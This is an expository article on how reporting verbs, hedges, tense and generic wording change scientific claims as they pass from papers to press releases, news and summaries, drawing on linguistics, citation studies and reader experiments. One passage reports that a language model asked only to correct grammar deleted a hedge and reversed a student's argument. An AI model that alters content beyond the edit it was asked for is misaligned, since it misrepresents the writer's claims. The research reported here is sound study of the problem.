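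The word "must" does not mark hearsay. Von Fintel and Gillies credit the philosopher Frank Jackson with the observation that someone who has read about the Battle of Hastings in a book wouldn't say that it "must have been fought in 1066". So a writer who has only read the trial paper shouldn't report it as "The drug must reduce pain", which sounds like the writer's own deduction. English marks hearsay with reporting verbs.

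### What a reporting verb commits its writer to

Reporting verbs differ in how strongly they commit the writer to the reported claim. One test is to add "but it doesn't" to the sentence and see whether the result is a contradiction. Another is to negate the verb and see whether the sentence still implies the claim.

| Kind of verb | Example | What the writer vouches for | Followed by "but it doesn't" | Negated |
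|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factive | The authors know that the drug reduces pain | The drug reduces pain, and the authors are aware of it | Contradiction | "Do not know that it reduces pain" normally still takes the effect for granted |
| Evidence-asserting | The authors showed that the drug reduces pain | The authors' evidence establishes the effect | Contradiction, if "showed" is meant strictly | "Did not show" leaves the effect open |
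| Neutral | The authors reported that the drug reduces pain | The authors made the claim | Fine | "Did not report" leaves the effect open |
| Distancing | The authors claimed that the drug reduces pain | The authors made the claim, and the writer may not believe it | Fine, and almost expected | "Did not claim" leaves the effect open |

Like "know", "showed" commits the writer to the effect, since nobody can show something that is false. But a writer who uses "know" also treats the effect as already accepted. Someone who asks "Do the authors know that the drug reduces pain?" apparently accepts that the drug works and is asking about the authors, whereas someone who asks "Did the authors show that the drug reduces pain?" is asking whether it works.

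These boundaries are less clear in use than in the table. In *Are there factive predicates*, Degen and Tonhauser asked people to judge how far speakers using various verbs took the embedded claim for granted. The judgments formed a continuum, with no gap between the verbs linguists call factive and the rest. Tonhauser and Degen again found no clear division in a further experiment. They allow that a real two-way distinction could produce the same continuum if many verbs are ambiguous. "Found" may be one such verb. "The team found out that the drug reduces pain, but it doesn't" is contradictory. But medical writers can write "An early study found that the drug reduces pain, but later trials did not", where "found" means little more than "obtained the result".

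"Claimed" is even harder to define. A writing guide from the University of Warwick lists "claim" among verbs for strong arguments, while one from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) lists it as neutral. Neither guide defines the verb as expressing doubt on the writer's part. Readers probably infer that doubt by the same kind of reasoning that takes them from "some" to "not all". The writer could have written "showed", and readers wonder why they didn't. If an article uses "claim" for every source, including those its writer agrees with, readers have no reason to infer doubt from the word.

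The subject of "suggest" determines whose tentative claim it is. The claim belongs to the authors in "The authors suggest" but to the writer in "The results suggest".

### When the attribution is only a source note

In *Parenthetical verbs* (1952), the Oxford philosopher J. O. Urmson observed that people often use verbs such as "believe" and "suppose" to guide a listener, for instance on how reliable a statement is, rather than to describe a state of mind. "I believe he's at home" is usually about where he is. Mandy Simons's *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition* (2007) extends the idea to reports about other people, including reports with factive verbs. In one of her examples, someone asks where Harriet was yesterday and hears "Henry discovered that she had a job interview at Princeton". The interview is the answer to the question, and Henry's discovery is mentioned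 only to explain how the speaker knows.

Simons calls the part of a sentence that answers the question its "main point". The same sentence can have different main points in different conversations. If a patient asks "Does this drug work?" and is told "The authors found that it reduces pain", the main point is that the drug reduces pain. If a funder asks what the authors have done with their grant, the main point of the same reply is that they made this finding.

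Even when the main point is in the embedded clause, the speaker still asserts that the authors found something, whatever the question was. Simons shows this with two ways of objecting, adapted here to the trial. A listener could say "But it doesn't, there's a bigger trial that found nothing", which rejects the answer but not the report. The listener could also say "No they didn't, I've read the paper", which accuses the speaker of misreporting the paper.

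This explains why attribution disappears so easily. Someone who is asked about the drug and wants to be brief will keep the answer and cut the source note. It also suggests that the cut does little harm when the reporting verb is factive. Someone who writes "The authors discovered that the drug reduces pain" has already endorsed the effect, because "discovered" entails it even when used as a source note. Shortening the sentence to "The drug reduces pain" adds no new commitment about the drug and removes only the information about who found the effect. That information may still matter to a reader who would want to know that the manufacturer ran the trial.

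When the reporting verb is neutral or distancing, cutting the reporting clause makes the writer seem to endorse the claim. In the worst case, it reverses the message. Simons discusses answers such as "Henry, falsely, said that she failed calculus", where the point is that she did *not* fail it. Similarly, a summarizer who extracts the embedded clause from "The company wrongly claimed that the drug is safe" is left with "The drug is safe".

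Simons also explains why "know" is a poor way to cite a source. "Henry knows that she was in Princeton" is an odd answer to "Where was Louise?", because the speaker has to vouch for Louise's whereabouts anyway, so Henry's knowledge adds nothing. "I know from Henry that she was in Princeton" is much better, since it identifies the source. This is presumably why research summaries use "found that" so often and almost never use "the authors know that".

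### Tense after a reporting verb

"The authors found that the drug reduces pain" fairly clearly reports a general claim, but "The authors found that the drug reduced pain" can report either a general claim or only the result of the trial. Similarly, "Mary said that John was sick" can report that Mary said "John was sick" or "John is sick". In the second case, the past tense of "was" only matches that of "said", an effect that linguists call sequence of tense. The past tense of "moved" in "Copernicus held that the earth moved around the sun" likewise doesn't imply that the earth has stopped moving.

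In English reported speech, a verb can be in the past tense to match an earlier past tense verb, without referring to the past. In "Last week the doctor decided that tomorrow she would tell her patient that he was getting his last dose", the dose is still to come. In the Japanese equivalent of "Mary said that John was sick", by contrast, a past tense after "said" can only mean that John was sick before Mary spoke.

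"The authors found that the drug reduced pain" may report either "The drug reduced pain in our patients" or "The drug reduces pain". Many English guides tell writers to avoid the present tense after a past-tense verb, so "reduced" may reflect a style rule rather than the paper's claim. Without the attribution, "The drug reduced pain" looks like a claim about one occasion, which is too narrow if the paper made a general claim. The sentence alone doesn't show which claim the paper made, so changing it to "The drug reduces pain" could either restore the general claim or overgeneralize a result about the paper's patients.

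When a present tense follows a past-tense verb of speech, the reported situation has to cover both the time of the original remark and the time of the report. Linguists call this a double-access reading. "Last month John said that Mary is pregnant" is fine, but "Ten years ago John said that Mary is pregnant" is absurd because no pregnancy lasts ten years. In *Embedded presents and the structure of narratives*, Anand and Toosarvandani (2020) describe exceptions in storytelling, where a present tense can refer to past events, but these are unlikely to appear in a research summary.

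In *Indexical time references and attitude reports* (2018), Gennari asks how such a report can attribute to John a belief that extends to the present when he was talking about last month. This puzzle mostly goes away for general claims, because "The drug reduces pain" has no end date and already applied to the future when the authors wrote it. But if they wrote only "The drug reduced pain in our patients", then "The authors found that the drug reduces pain" attributes to them a claim about today's patients that they never made.

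The present tense does not commit the writer to the effect, since "The authors reported that the drug reduces pain, but it doesn't" is consistent. But the present tense does tend to suggest that the claim is of current interest, and people may read the past tense differently because the writer could have used the present. Altshuler and Schwarzschild, in *Correlating Cessation with Double Access*, link double access to the "no longer" inference, which the nurse drew when she concluded that Scotty's anxiety had passed.

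### Languages with a grammar of sources

English speakers can leave out where they got their information. Speakers of Tariana, an Arawak language of the Brazilian Amazon, have to indicate it with an ending on the verb. Linguists call such markers evidentials:

| Nu-nami | karaka | di-merita-**naka** |
|---|---|---|
| my-father's.younger.brother | chicken | he-fry-PRESENT.VISUAL |

This means "My uncle is frying chicken", and the ending *-naka* indicates that the speaker can see him. Replacing *-naka* with *-mha* indicates that the speaker can smell the chicken but can't see the uncle. An English translator would probably write the same sentence for both.

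The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald (2015) classifies evidential systems by the number of choices they offer. Some languages, including two close relatives of Tariana, only separate reported information from everything else. Others distinguish between what the speaker witnessed, what they inferred and what they heard from someone. A few have one marker for hearsay in general and another, the quotative, for information from a particular source, which is closer to "the authors found that".

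On the narrower definitions, an evidential mainly marks the source of information, and any suggestion of doubt is a further inference, so an evidential is not necessarily a hedge. A speaker who marks that they smelled chicken frying may be certain that it was. English "must" is similar in that it marks an inference that may be certain, but English has no obligatory ending to mark what someone has read in a paper. If a writer drops "the study found that", the sentence is still grammatical, and readers can't tell from it that the attribution is missing.

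### Taking one sentence apart

Consider "The authors suggest that X may reduce Y in some patients", where X is the back-pain drug and Y is pain. The qualifiers fit inside one another:

$$\text{authors suggest}\,[\;\text{may}\,[\;\text{some patients}\,[\;\text{X reduces Y}\;]\,]\,]$$

Removing them from the outside in gives four sentences, and a different discovery would show each of them to be false.

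| Sentence | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The authors suggest that X may reduce Y in some patients | The authors made no such suggestion |
| X may reduce Y in some patients | The writer's evidence rules out that X helps anyone |
| X reduces Y in some patients | X helps nobody |
| X reduces Y | Pain relief is not a regular effect of X, even if it helps a few people |

A writer can defend "the authors suggest that X may help" by pointing to the paper. Removing "the authors suggest" leaves a claim that is still very weak, but "may" now depends on the writer's evidence instead of the authors'. Someone who has read only this paper can hardly say what the rest of the evidence rules out. Removing "may" changes the claim the most. If the evidence leaves a 5% chance that X helps anybody at all, "X may help" is true and "X helps" is probably false.

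Removing an inner layer first leads to a different kind of mistake. "The authors suggest that X reduces Y" keeps the attribution but drops "may" and "some patients". Whatever the drug does, the writer has said nothing false about it, but may well have misreported the paper. How badly depends partly on whether "suggest" and "may" express separate doubts or the same one. If they express the same doubt, "suggest" can express it alone, and dropping "some patients" misrepresents the paper more than dropping "may".

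Verbs in a longer chain of reports also keep their own meanings. Simons reports an example from von Fintel, in which someone explains Louise's absence with "I hear that Bill says that Peter suspects she's looking for another job". The main point is the job hunt, but the speaker also makes a claim about what Bill said, and Bill makes one about what Peter suspects. Shortening this to "Bill suspects she's looking for another job" attributes Peter's suspicion to Bill.

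Moving a layer can change a claim as much as removing it. "Some authors suggest that X may reduce Y in patients" contains nearly the same words as the original, but "some" now limits the authors instead of the patients. "The authors may suggest that X reduces Y in some patients" expresses doubt about what the authors wrote. Hengeveld and Dall'Aglio Hattnher (2015) find layers of this kind in grammar. They sort evidentials into four classes by how much of the sentence each applies to, with markers of reported information outermost.

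The order of "may" and a quantifier such as "some" or "all" does not always matter. For a fixed group of patients, "It may be that X helps some of them" and "There are some whom X may help" are true in the same circumstances, because each requires one open possibility in which one patient benefits. With "all", the order can affect whether the sentence is true. Suppose 100 of the 200 patients get the drug, the other 100 get a placebo, and the doctor doesn't know who is in which group. She can truly say of each patient, "This one may be on the drug". She can't truly say "It may be that all of them are on the drug", because she knows that half are not.

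In medical writing, changing the order of layers probably does the most harm when one of them is negation. "The trial did not show that X reduces Y" is true of a trial with too few patients to detect any effect. "The trial showed that X does not reduce Y" requires a trial good enough to rule out a worthwhile effect, and a patient who reads it might reasonably stop taking X.

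## Corpus studies of findings passed from writer to writer

Researchers study what happens to qualifiers in practice by collecting a corpus of texts in which one writer restates another's finding, then comparing the wording. Such a corpus can show whether claims become stronger or weaker, and how often. It is much less useful for finding out why a writer dropped a qualifier, or whether the evidence justified the stronger claim.

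### How a claim becomes a fact

In the 1970s the French sociologist Bruno Latour observed the work of a laboratory that studied hormones. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of their book *Laboratory Life*, sort scientists' statements into five types. The examples here use the back-pain drug:

| Type | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculation, often at the end of a paper or in private talk | Perhaps the drug reduces pain |
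| 2 | Claim whose wording draws attention to the evidence, or to the lack of it | There is some evidence that the drug reduces pain |
| 3 | Assertion with a source attached | Smith reported that the drug reduces pain |
| 4 | Plain assertion | The drug reduces pain |
| 5 | Shared knowledge that needs no citation and often goes unsaid | A doctor prescribes the drug for pain without giving a reason |

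According to Latour and Woolgar, the scientists tried to produce as many type 4 statements as they could. They wanted colleagues to drop the qualifiers from their claims and use them as facts, preferably with a citation. One of the laboratory's papers concluded that a synthetic substance inhibits growth hormone in rats. Between 1974 and 1977 it drew 62 citations from 53 papers. Of these, 31 used the conclusion as a fact in an introduction, four added new data in support, and one raised doubts about a measurement.

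Scientists also put qualifiers back. In one conversation, a researcher, John, told a colleague, K, that since melatonin inhibits a certain hormone, K could not be sure of measuring anything but melatonin. K replied, "I don't believe these data". John had treated the melatonin effect as a fact, and K turned it back into a claim.

Latour and Woolgar warn against inferring a statement's status from its form alone. Depending on the context, deleting "Smith reported that" may make a claim look more like a fact of nature, because it hides the person who produced it, or may make the claim look unsupported, because it removes the reference that gave it weight.

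The linguist Ken Hyland treated hedging as a normal part of research writing in his 1998 book *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles*. Researchers hedge to claim no more than their data support and to acknowledge that colleagues still have to be persuaded. On that view, later writers can rightly drop the hedge once new evidence has settled the question, but dropping it without new evidence is harmful.

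### A hypothesis about muscle disease

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied the belief that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He searched 766 papers, found 242 with statements on the subject, and recorded the 675 citations given for those statements.

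Part of the belief was that the protein builds up early, before other abnormalities appear in the muscle. One paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the unhedged claim that the deposits come before a particular kind of damage. Greenberg calls this change from hypothesis to fact "citation transmutation". He found the idea in 27 papers, stated as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact and supported by 37 citations. Nine of the 37 led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events, and he calls these "dead end citations".

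Writers also overstated data that they cited correctly. One team looked for the protein in five patients, found none in three, and found it in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation. Greenberg allows that whether it confirms anything is debatable, but the later authors certainly left out the word "few".

Of the ten papers with original data on the claim, four supported it and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supporting papers received 94% of the citations. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. In 28 of these patients no muscle fibres were affected, and in the other seven no more than five were, out of the thousands in a typical biopsy.

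Greenberg counted 220,553 supporting "citation paths", chains in which one paper cites another, which may cite a third. If, for example, 20 papers cite a review that cites four data papers, those 24 citations create 80 two-step paths. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the paths in the network. The total therefore shows how heavily authors relied on a few reviews, but it is a poor measure of how many of them had independently looked at the evidence.

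Greenberg ran no experiments on whether the protein is really there. He also chose which belief to study, so his figures don't measure how common the problem is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in 51 follow-up studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, where an article that questioned the operation received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies a similar method to figures about food and water, and counts the citation chains that end in a document that cites no source or doesn't contain the claim. Researchers presumably pick claims they already suspect, so these studies show that a hypothesis can come to be treated as fact through citation alone, but not how often this happens.

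### From paper to press release to news story

Estimating an error rate requires a sample that wasn't chosen for its errors. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined all 462 press releases on published health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the original papers and with 668 news stories.

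For studies whose data were only correlational, the team rated causal wording on a seven-point scale. After "no statement" and "no relation", the levels run:

1. Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates.
2. Drinking wine is linked to cancer risk.
3. Drinking wine might increase cancer risk.
4. Drinking wine can increase cancer risk.
5. Drinking wine increases cancer risk.

A press release counted as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale than the paper's. The scale combines two kinds of change, and the resulting percentages don't separate them. Going from "might increase" to "increases" removes a hedge, whereas going from "is associated with" to "might increase" adds a hedge but introduces a causal claim. The team took the paper's level from the strongest statement in its abstract or discussion, so a press release that repeated that statement did not count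 as exaggerated.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from correlational data | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger conclusion about humans from studies of animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

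For causal claims, the odds that a news story was exaggerated were about 4.3 to 1 when the press release was exaggerated and 0.2 to 1 when it was not, an odds ratio of about 20. Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the text the university had sent out, usually with the scientists' approval.

The association doesn't prove that journalists copied the bolder claims from press releases. Some papers may be open to a bold reading, which a press officer and a journalist could each reach independently. Sumner and colleagues accept this, but point to other evidence that journalists get most of their science news from press releases, which makes copying the more likely explanation.

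It isn't clear that exaggerating in press releases helps universities get into the newspapers. Among releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9 to 22 percentage points, so a useful gain is still possible. Releases that included a caveat about a causal claim were no less likely to get coverage than those without one. But caveats were rare, and press officers may have included them only when they expected coverage anyway. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report fewer overstatements after this research appeared, although a fall over time could have other causes.

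Sumner and colleagues did not judge whether the stronger claims were justified. A press release that is bolder than the paper could be closer to the truth if the researchers were too cautious. The team assumes this is unusual, because pressure to publish should push researchers to claim at least as much as they can defend.

### Broad claims in the papers themselves

*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) gives that assumption some support. The researchers reviewed 533 prospective studies published in four leading medical journals between January 2022 and May 2023, looking for claims in which authors extended their own results beyond the people studied. They counted present-tense claims with "may" as extending the result, but not past-tense claims.

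| Journal | Articles with a generalized claim | Articles with a generic |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 84% | 77% |
| *BMJ* | 76% | 69% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 46% | 39% |
| *JAMA* | 19% | 12% |

Overall, 53% of the articles contained a generalized claim and 46% contained a generic, well below the 70% to 89% that DeJesus and others had found for generics in fields such as psychology. The journals differ surprisingly widely, and Peters and colleagues suggest that editors may be part of the reason. *JAMA* tells its authors to avoid "overgeneralization", while *The Lancet* asks them for a "general interpretation" of their results. If so, the scope of a published claim depends partly on house style, which would complicate any comparison that treats a paper's wording as a record of what its authors believe.

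Peters and colleagues tested indirectly whether the broad claims were justified. If researchers generalized when they had better evidence, articles with broad claims should have had larger samples, or samples from more countries. Peters and colleagues found no sign of either. In 88% of the articles with broad claims, the authors neither named a national population in those claims nor gave a reason to think that patients in other countries would respond similarly. Such omissions can matter because patients' responses sometimes differ. The blood thinner clopidogrel, for example, works less well in Pacific Islanders.

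Still, the test is rough. A small trial of a drug with a dramatic effect can support a general claim better than a huge trial of a drug that barely works. Authors may also rely on background knowledge that their readers share, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge. A generalization counts as unsupported here if its support is missing from the article, and some of these claims are surely true.

In 335 of the articles, the authors mentioned limits on how far their results would generalize, but in just over half of these they made generalized claims anyway. A writer who accurately quotes the conclusion of one of those articles without the paragraph on limitations will pass on a broad claim.

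The team also examined 143 summaries that *NEJM Journal Watch* had written for practising doctors. Of these, 55% contained a generalized claim and 48% a generic, almost the same as in the original articles. In the 100 cases where the team had both texts, it again found no significant difference. By this measure, the summaries were no broader than the research. However, the percentages would also stay the same if ten summaries broadened a claim and ten others narrowed one, even though all 20 would be unfaithful.

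### Changes in both directions

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) matched 800 findings from papers in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science with versions of the same findings from news stories or tweets. Annotators with a degree in a relevant subject rated how certain each version sounded, whether it described a cause or a correlation, and which version was more general.

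The rated certainty differed in 60% of the pairs and the type of relation in 54%. In 49% of the pairs, the reported version was more general. One paper, for instance, described a correlation between dieting among adolescents and their fathers' conversations about weight. In the reported version, "parents" who talk to "kids" about weight "could" cause eating disorders. The writer broadened the groups and turned a correlation into a cause, but also expressed less certainty than the researchers had.

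The 60% figure from Wührl and colleagues is not a reliable estimate of how much science reporting distorts certainty. They left out pairs in which the two versions were almost identical, so faithful copies are underrepresented. The annotators also agreed only weakly (their kappa was about 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so two sentences that express the same certainty could easily get different labels and be counted as a change.

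Random errors of this kind should affect both directions about equally, so the balance between them is more informative than the total. Certainty rose in 33% of the pairs, which leaves about 27% in which it fell. For generality, the imbalance is larger:

| Source of the report | More general than the paper | More specific than the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Science news | 42.5% | 28.5% |
| Tweets | 67.4% | 16.5% |

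The evidence that reporters broaden claims is thus better than the evidence that they strengthen them. However, annotators may have mistaken plain language for broader claims, since "kids" sounds vaguer than "adolescents" even when both words refer to the same people.

Wührl and colleagues then trained a program on these labels and applied it to about 107,000 further pairs. It labelled the vast majority of findings in tweets as more certain than the originals, whereas the human annotators had done so for only 33% of tweets. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that the program may have treated the blunt style of tweets as certainty.

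### Hedging since ChatGPT

These corpora are mostly or entirely human writing. Researchers have since looked for signs that language models are changing how scientists hedge. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and divided them at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Using a word list based on Hyland's work, they counted ten hedges, such as "may", "possibly" and "suggest". The rate fell by 23%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before the release to 1.45 after it. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000.

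The average abstract in the collection has 177 words, so this is a fall from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The result is statistically very secure because the sample is large, but the difference between individual abstracts is small. The published test statistic implies that if we pick one abstract from each period at random, the older one has the higher rate of hedging about 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

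Jang and colleagues found that hedging declined at both NeurIPS (31%) and ICLR (21%), the two conferences with papers from both periods, so a change in the mix of conferences doesn't explain the decline. They argue that a shift in the field's norms should also have made assertive words more common. They write that a loss of hedges alone is "consistent with" writers using models that remove cautious wording, and they limit the claim to machine learning and language processing.

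Their argument is suggestive but not very strong. A fashion for crisper abstracts could also lead writers to drop "potentially" without adding "outperform". The team compared periods and did not identify which papers were written with a model's help. They cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Even if all of those abstracts had lost every hedge, the average would have fallen by only about as much as it did. So either machine-learning researchers used models much more than that, which is quite possible, or something else contributed. It would help to know whether hedging fell most in the papers with the clearest signs of model use.

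The word list also omits other qualifiers, such as the quantifier "often" in "existing methods often". That phrase was one of those that spread fastest after 2022, becoming ten times as common.

Jang and colleagues state their own finding more confidently in the introduction, where they describe it as evidence that model-assisted writing "produces more confident yet homogenized scientific prose". They add the hedge "consistent with" and restrict the claim to one field only later in the paper, so anyone who cites only the introduction will pass on the stronger claim.

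Comparing different revisions of the same draft gives better evidence of cause. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three of the smaller commercial models, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay. The models changed the content more than the students had, and tended to push all the essays in the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar.

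In one example, a student wrote that since the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A model asked to correct the grammar deleted "perhaps". It also reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This shows that a model can remove a hedge during a supposedly superficial edit, but not how often that happens, because the main analysis measures overall changes in content and does not count hedges.

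Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model were 69% more likely to write an essay that took neither side than those who wrote without one. A model classified the essays, and the heavy-use group had only 27 people. But the result conflicts with the idea that models simply make writers more assertive. A writer can avoid commitment by presenting both sides in flat declarative sentences, and counting "may" and "perhaps" would not detect this.

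## Experiments with human readers

Dropping "some" or changing a tense misleads people only if they understand the two versions differently. To test this, psychologists show people the same finding in different words and ask the same questions about it.

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) tested generics about invented animals called lorches, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. People who learned what percentage of lorches had purple feathers often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" at fairly low percentages, but people who learned only the sentence assumed that nearly all lorches had them. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) puts the average percentage at which people accepted the sentence at about 70%, and the average they inferred from it at about 95%. "Most lorches have purple feathers" produced no such gap. So colleagues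 who have seen the data may accept a researcher's generic as true, while other readers may infer too high a figure from it.

### Generics in psychology papers

In *Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (2019), Jasmine DeJesus, Maureen Callanan and colleagues looked for generics in 1,149 articles published in 11 psychology journals in 2015 and 2016. They read only the title, the abstract and the "highlights", a very short list of findings that these journals ask for. They found at least one generic describing the results in 89% of the articles (UC Santa Cruz, 2019).

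That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single generic is enough for an article to count. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman, 2020) also gives the share of sentences that are generic: 16% in abstracts, 40% in highlights and apparently 87% in titles. (The paper's summary assigns the 87% to abstracts and gives the share of articles as 79% instead of 89%, both probably errors.) Someone who reads a whole abstract will therefore usually see more carefully worded sentences alongside a generic, unlike someone who reads only the title. Authors with larger samples were no more likely to use generics. Those who described their participants' racial background were less likely to, perhaps because writing down who took part reminds an author of who was left out.

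The team then ran three experiments with 1,578 online participants and students. In one pair of summaries, the generic version was "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment". The careful version began "Some people with dysphoria were less sensitive" and ended with "under certain circumstances". Readers judged findings more important when they were written in the generic style.

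The careful version differs from the generic in three ways, so this comparison can't show which of them readers noticed. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, point out that when only the tense differed, four of the team's experiments (3a to 3d) found no difference in how important readers judged the generic and past-tense versions to be. The difference returned when readers saw both versions together and had to pick the more important one. Readers can evidently tell the two apart when they compare them directly, but people rarely read research that way.

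Importance ratings also measure scope only indirectly. A cure that works for everybody would matter more than one that works for a few, so a reader who rates the generic as more important may simply have understood that it is a broader claim. Ratings of how general or conclusive the findings seemed were less consistent, and generics scored higher in only some of the experiments.

Any effect of a title may fade once the reader has more information. *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* describes a randomized trial in which 144 people at lectures on evidence-based medicine read an abstract whose title either stated the result or did not. Those whose title stated the result were slightly less confident in the finding, though the difference was not significant. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and people at a lecture on judging evidence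 are probably cautious readers.

### "Some" and the past tense in headlines

Clelland and Haigh tested the same distinctions on news headlines. They took 18 real ones, such as "Plasma Therapy Helps Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients", and made two further versions of each by changing "helps" to "helped" or adding "some" before the patients. Each of 101 adults read all 18 headlines, six in each wording, and answered four questions about every one.

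| Question | "Helps patients" | "Helped patients" | "Helps some patients" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is the finding? (0–7) | 5.43 | 5.54 | 5.27 |
| How likely is it to extend to people from diverse backgrounds? (0–7) | 4.84 | 4.86 | 4.72 |
| How many people took part? (seven size bands) | 4.14 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| What percentage of such patients would benefit? | 54.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

"Some" lowered the answers to every question, although the difference on the question about diverse backgrounds was not significant. The past tense did not reliably lower the answers to any question. Based on the standard errors, its estimated effect on the percentage of patients ranges from a drop of 1.4 points to a rise of 2.9, which rules out a large effect.

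Even the word "some" lowered readers' estimates of the share of patients who benefited by only four points, to exactly half on average. A reader who reasons that the writer would have said "most" if most patients had benefited should give an estimate well below half. Many people may answer "about half" when they have no idea.

The generic about the treatment also didn't lead readers to think that nearly all patients would benefit, unlike the generic about lorches, which readers took to apply to nearly all of them. Readers presumably knew that few treatments work for everyone. Tessler and Goodman's model predicts this because its listener combines the generic with what they already expect of similar things.

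Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers who want to convey limits have to state them explicitly. That seems right for tense, but their evidence that "some" fixes the problem is weaker. A fourth version of the headline with an actual number would have been interesting.

### Three wordings, 432 people and two models

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked whether scientists read these sentences as other people do. They took 18 conclusions from recent articles, nine in psychology and nine in biomedicine, and wrote each in three ways:

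- generic, as in "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"
- past tense, with "reduced"
- hedged, with "The study suggests that" (12 conclusions) or "might" (6 conclusions)

The 432 participants were 192 laypeople, with at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each participant saw six conclusions in each wording. They rated from 1 to 5 how widely each conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers also gave the survey 50 times to each of two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Fifty chats with one model mainly show how consistently that model answers, so they are not much like responses from fifty people.

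The figures below are the differences from the generic, in points on the five-point scale, across the people and the models together.

| Rating | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| How widely it applies | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Impact | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Both changes made a conclusion seem narrower. The past tense also made it slightly more credible, by only 0.05 of a point, which should reassure authors who worry that readers won't believe a modest claim. Most of that gain came from the specialists. Based on the published coefficients, the gain for laypeople was roughly zero.

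The lower ratings for hedged claims are surprising. "Statins might reduce the risk" is true whenever "Statins reduce the risk" is, so people rating the sentence itself should have rated the hedged version at least as likely to be true. They probably rated the finding instead, and took the writer's caution as a sign that the evidence was weak.

Averaged over the three wordings, psychologists rated the conclusions 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. Both models rated the conclusions broader and more credible than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher for breadth and 1.05 points higher for credibility, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 and 0.69 points higher.

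The wording also made more difference to specialists. Psychologists lowered their ratings for the past tense by about half a point more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by about a quarter of a point more. Peters and colleagues had expected the opposite, on the theory that scientists know what their colleagues mean, supply the missing limits themselves, and so read "reduces" and "reduced" as nearly the same claim. The team concludes that specialists are more alert to overgeneralization in their own fields. A more mundane explanation for the psychologists is that their standard style guide prescribes the past tense for results and the present for conclusions, and years of following that rule would lead them to see a meaning in the tense that others miss.

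The models' response to tense is easy to misread. The article describes them as adjusting their ratings "upward" from generic to past tense, but the coefficients behind this, +0.20 for ChatGPT-5 and +0.28 for DeepSeek, are differences from the laypeople, whose own ratings went down. Combining these differences with the overall effect of −0.36 and the size of each group gives a rough estimate for each:

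| Group | Approximate change from generic to past tense |
|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.7 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.5 |
| Laypeople | −0.25 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 |

So the models probably didn't rate past-tense conclusions as broader than generics. They seem to have made no distinction between the two.

Some of the conclusions were poorly suited to the experiment. One was that a vaccine is safe "in newborn infants", and it is hard to say whether that applies to "all people". Another, "Parental phubbing happens when parents ignore their children due to excessive smartphone use", is a definition and makes little sense in the past tense. The researchers also didn't ask whether people already knew the findings, and a doctor who has prescribed statins for years will think they work in most patients whatever tense the sentence is in.

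### Which wording people choose

At the end of the survey, Peters and colleagues asked which of four sentences would best report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. These are the shares among the 345 people who made a choice and in the 50 chats with each model:

| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment | 64% | 48% | 56% |
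| XYZ was an effective treatment | 16% | 0% | 40% |
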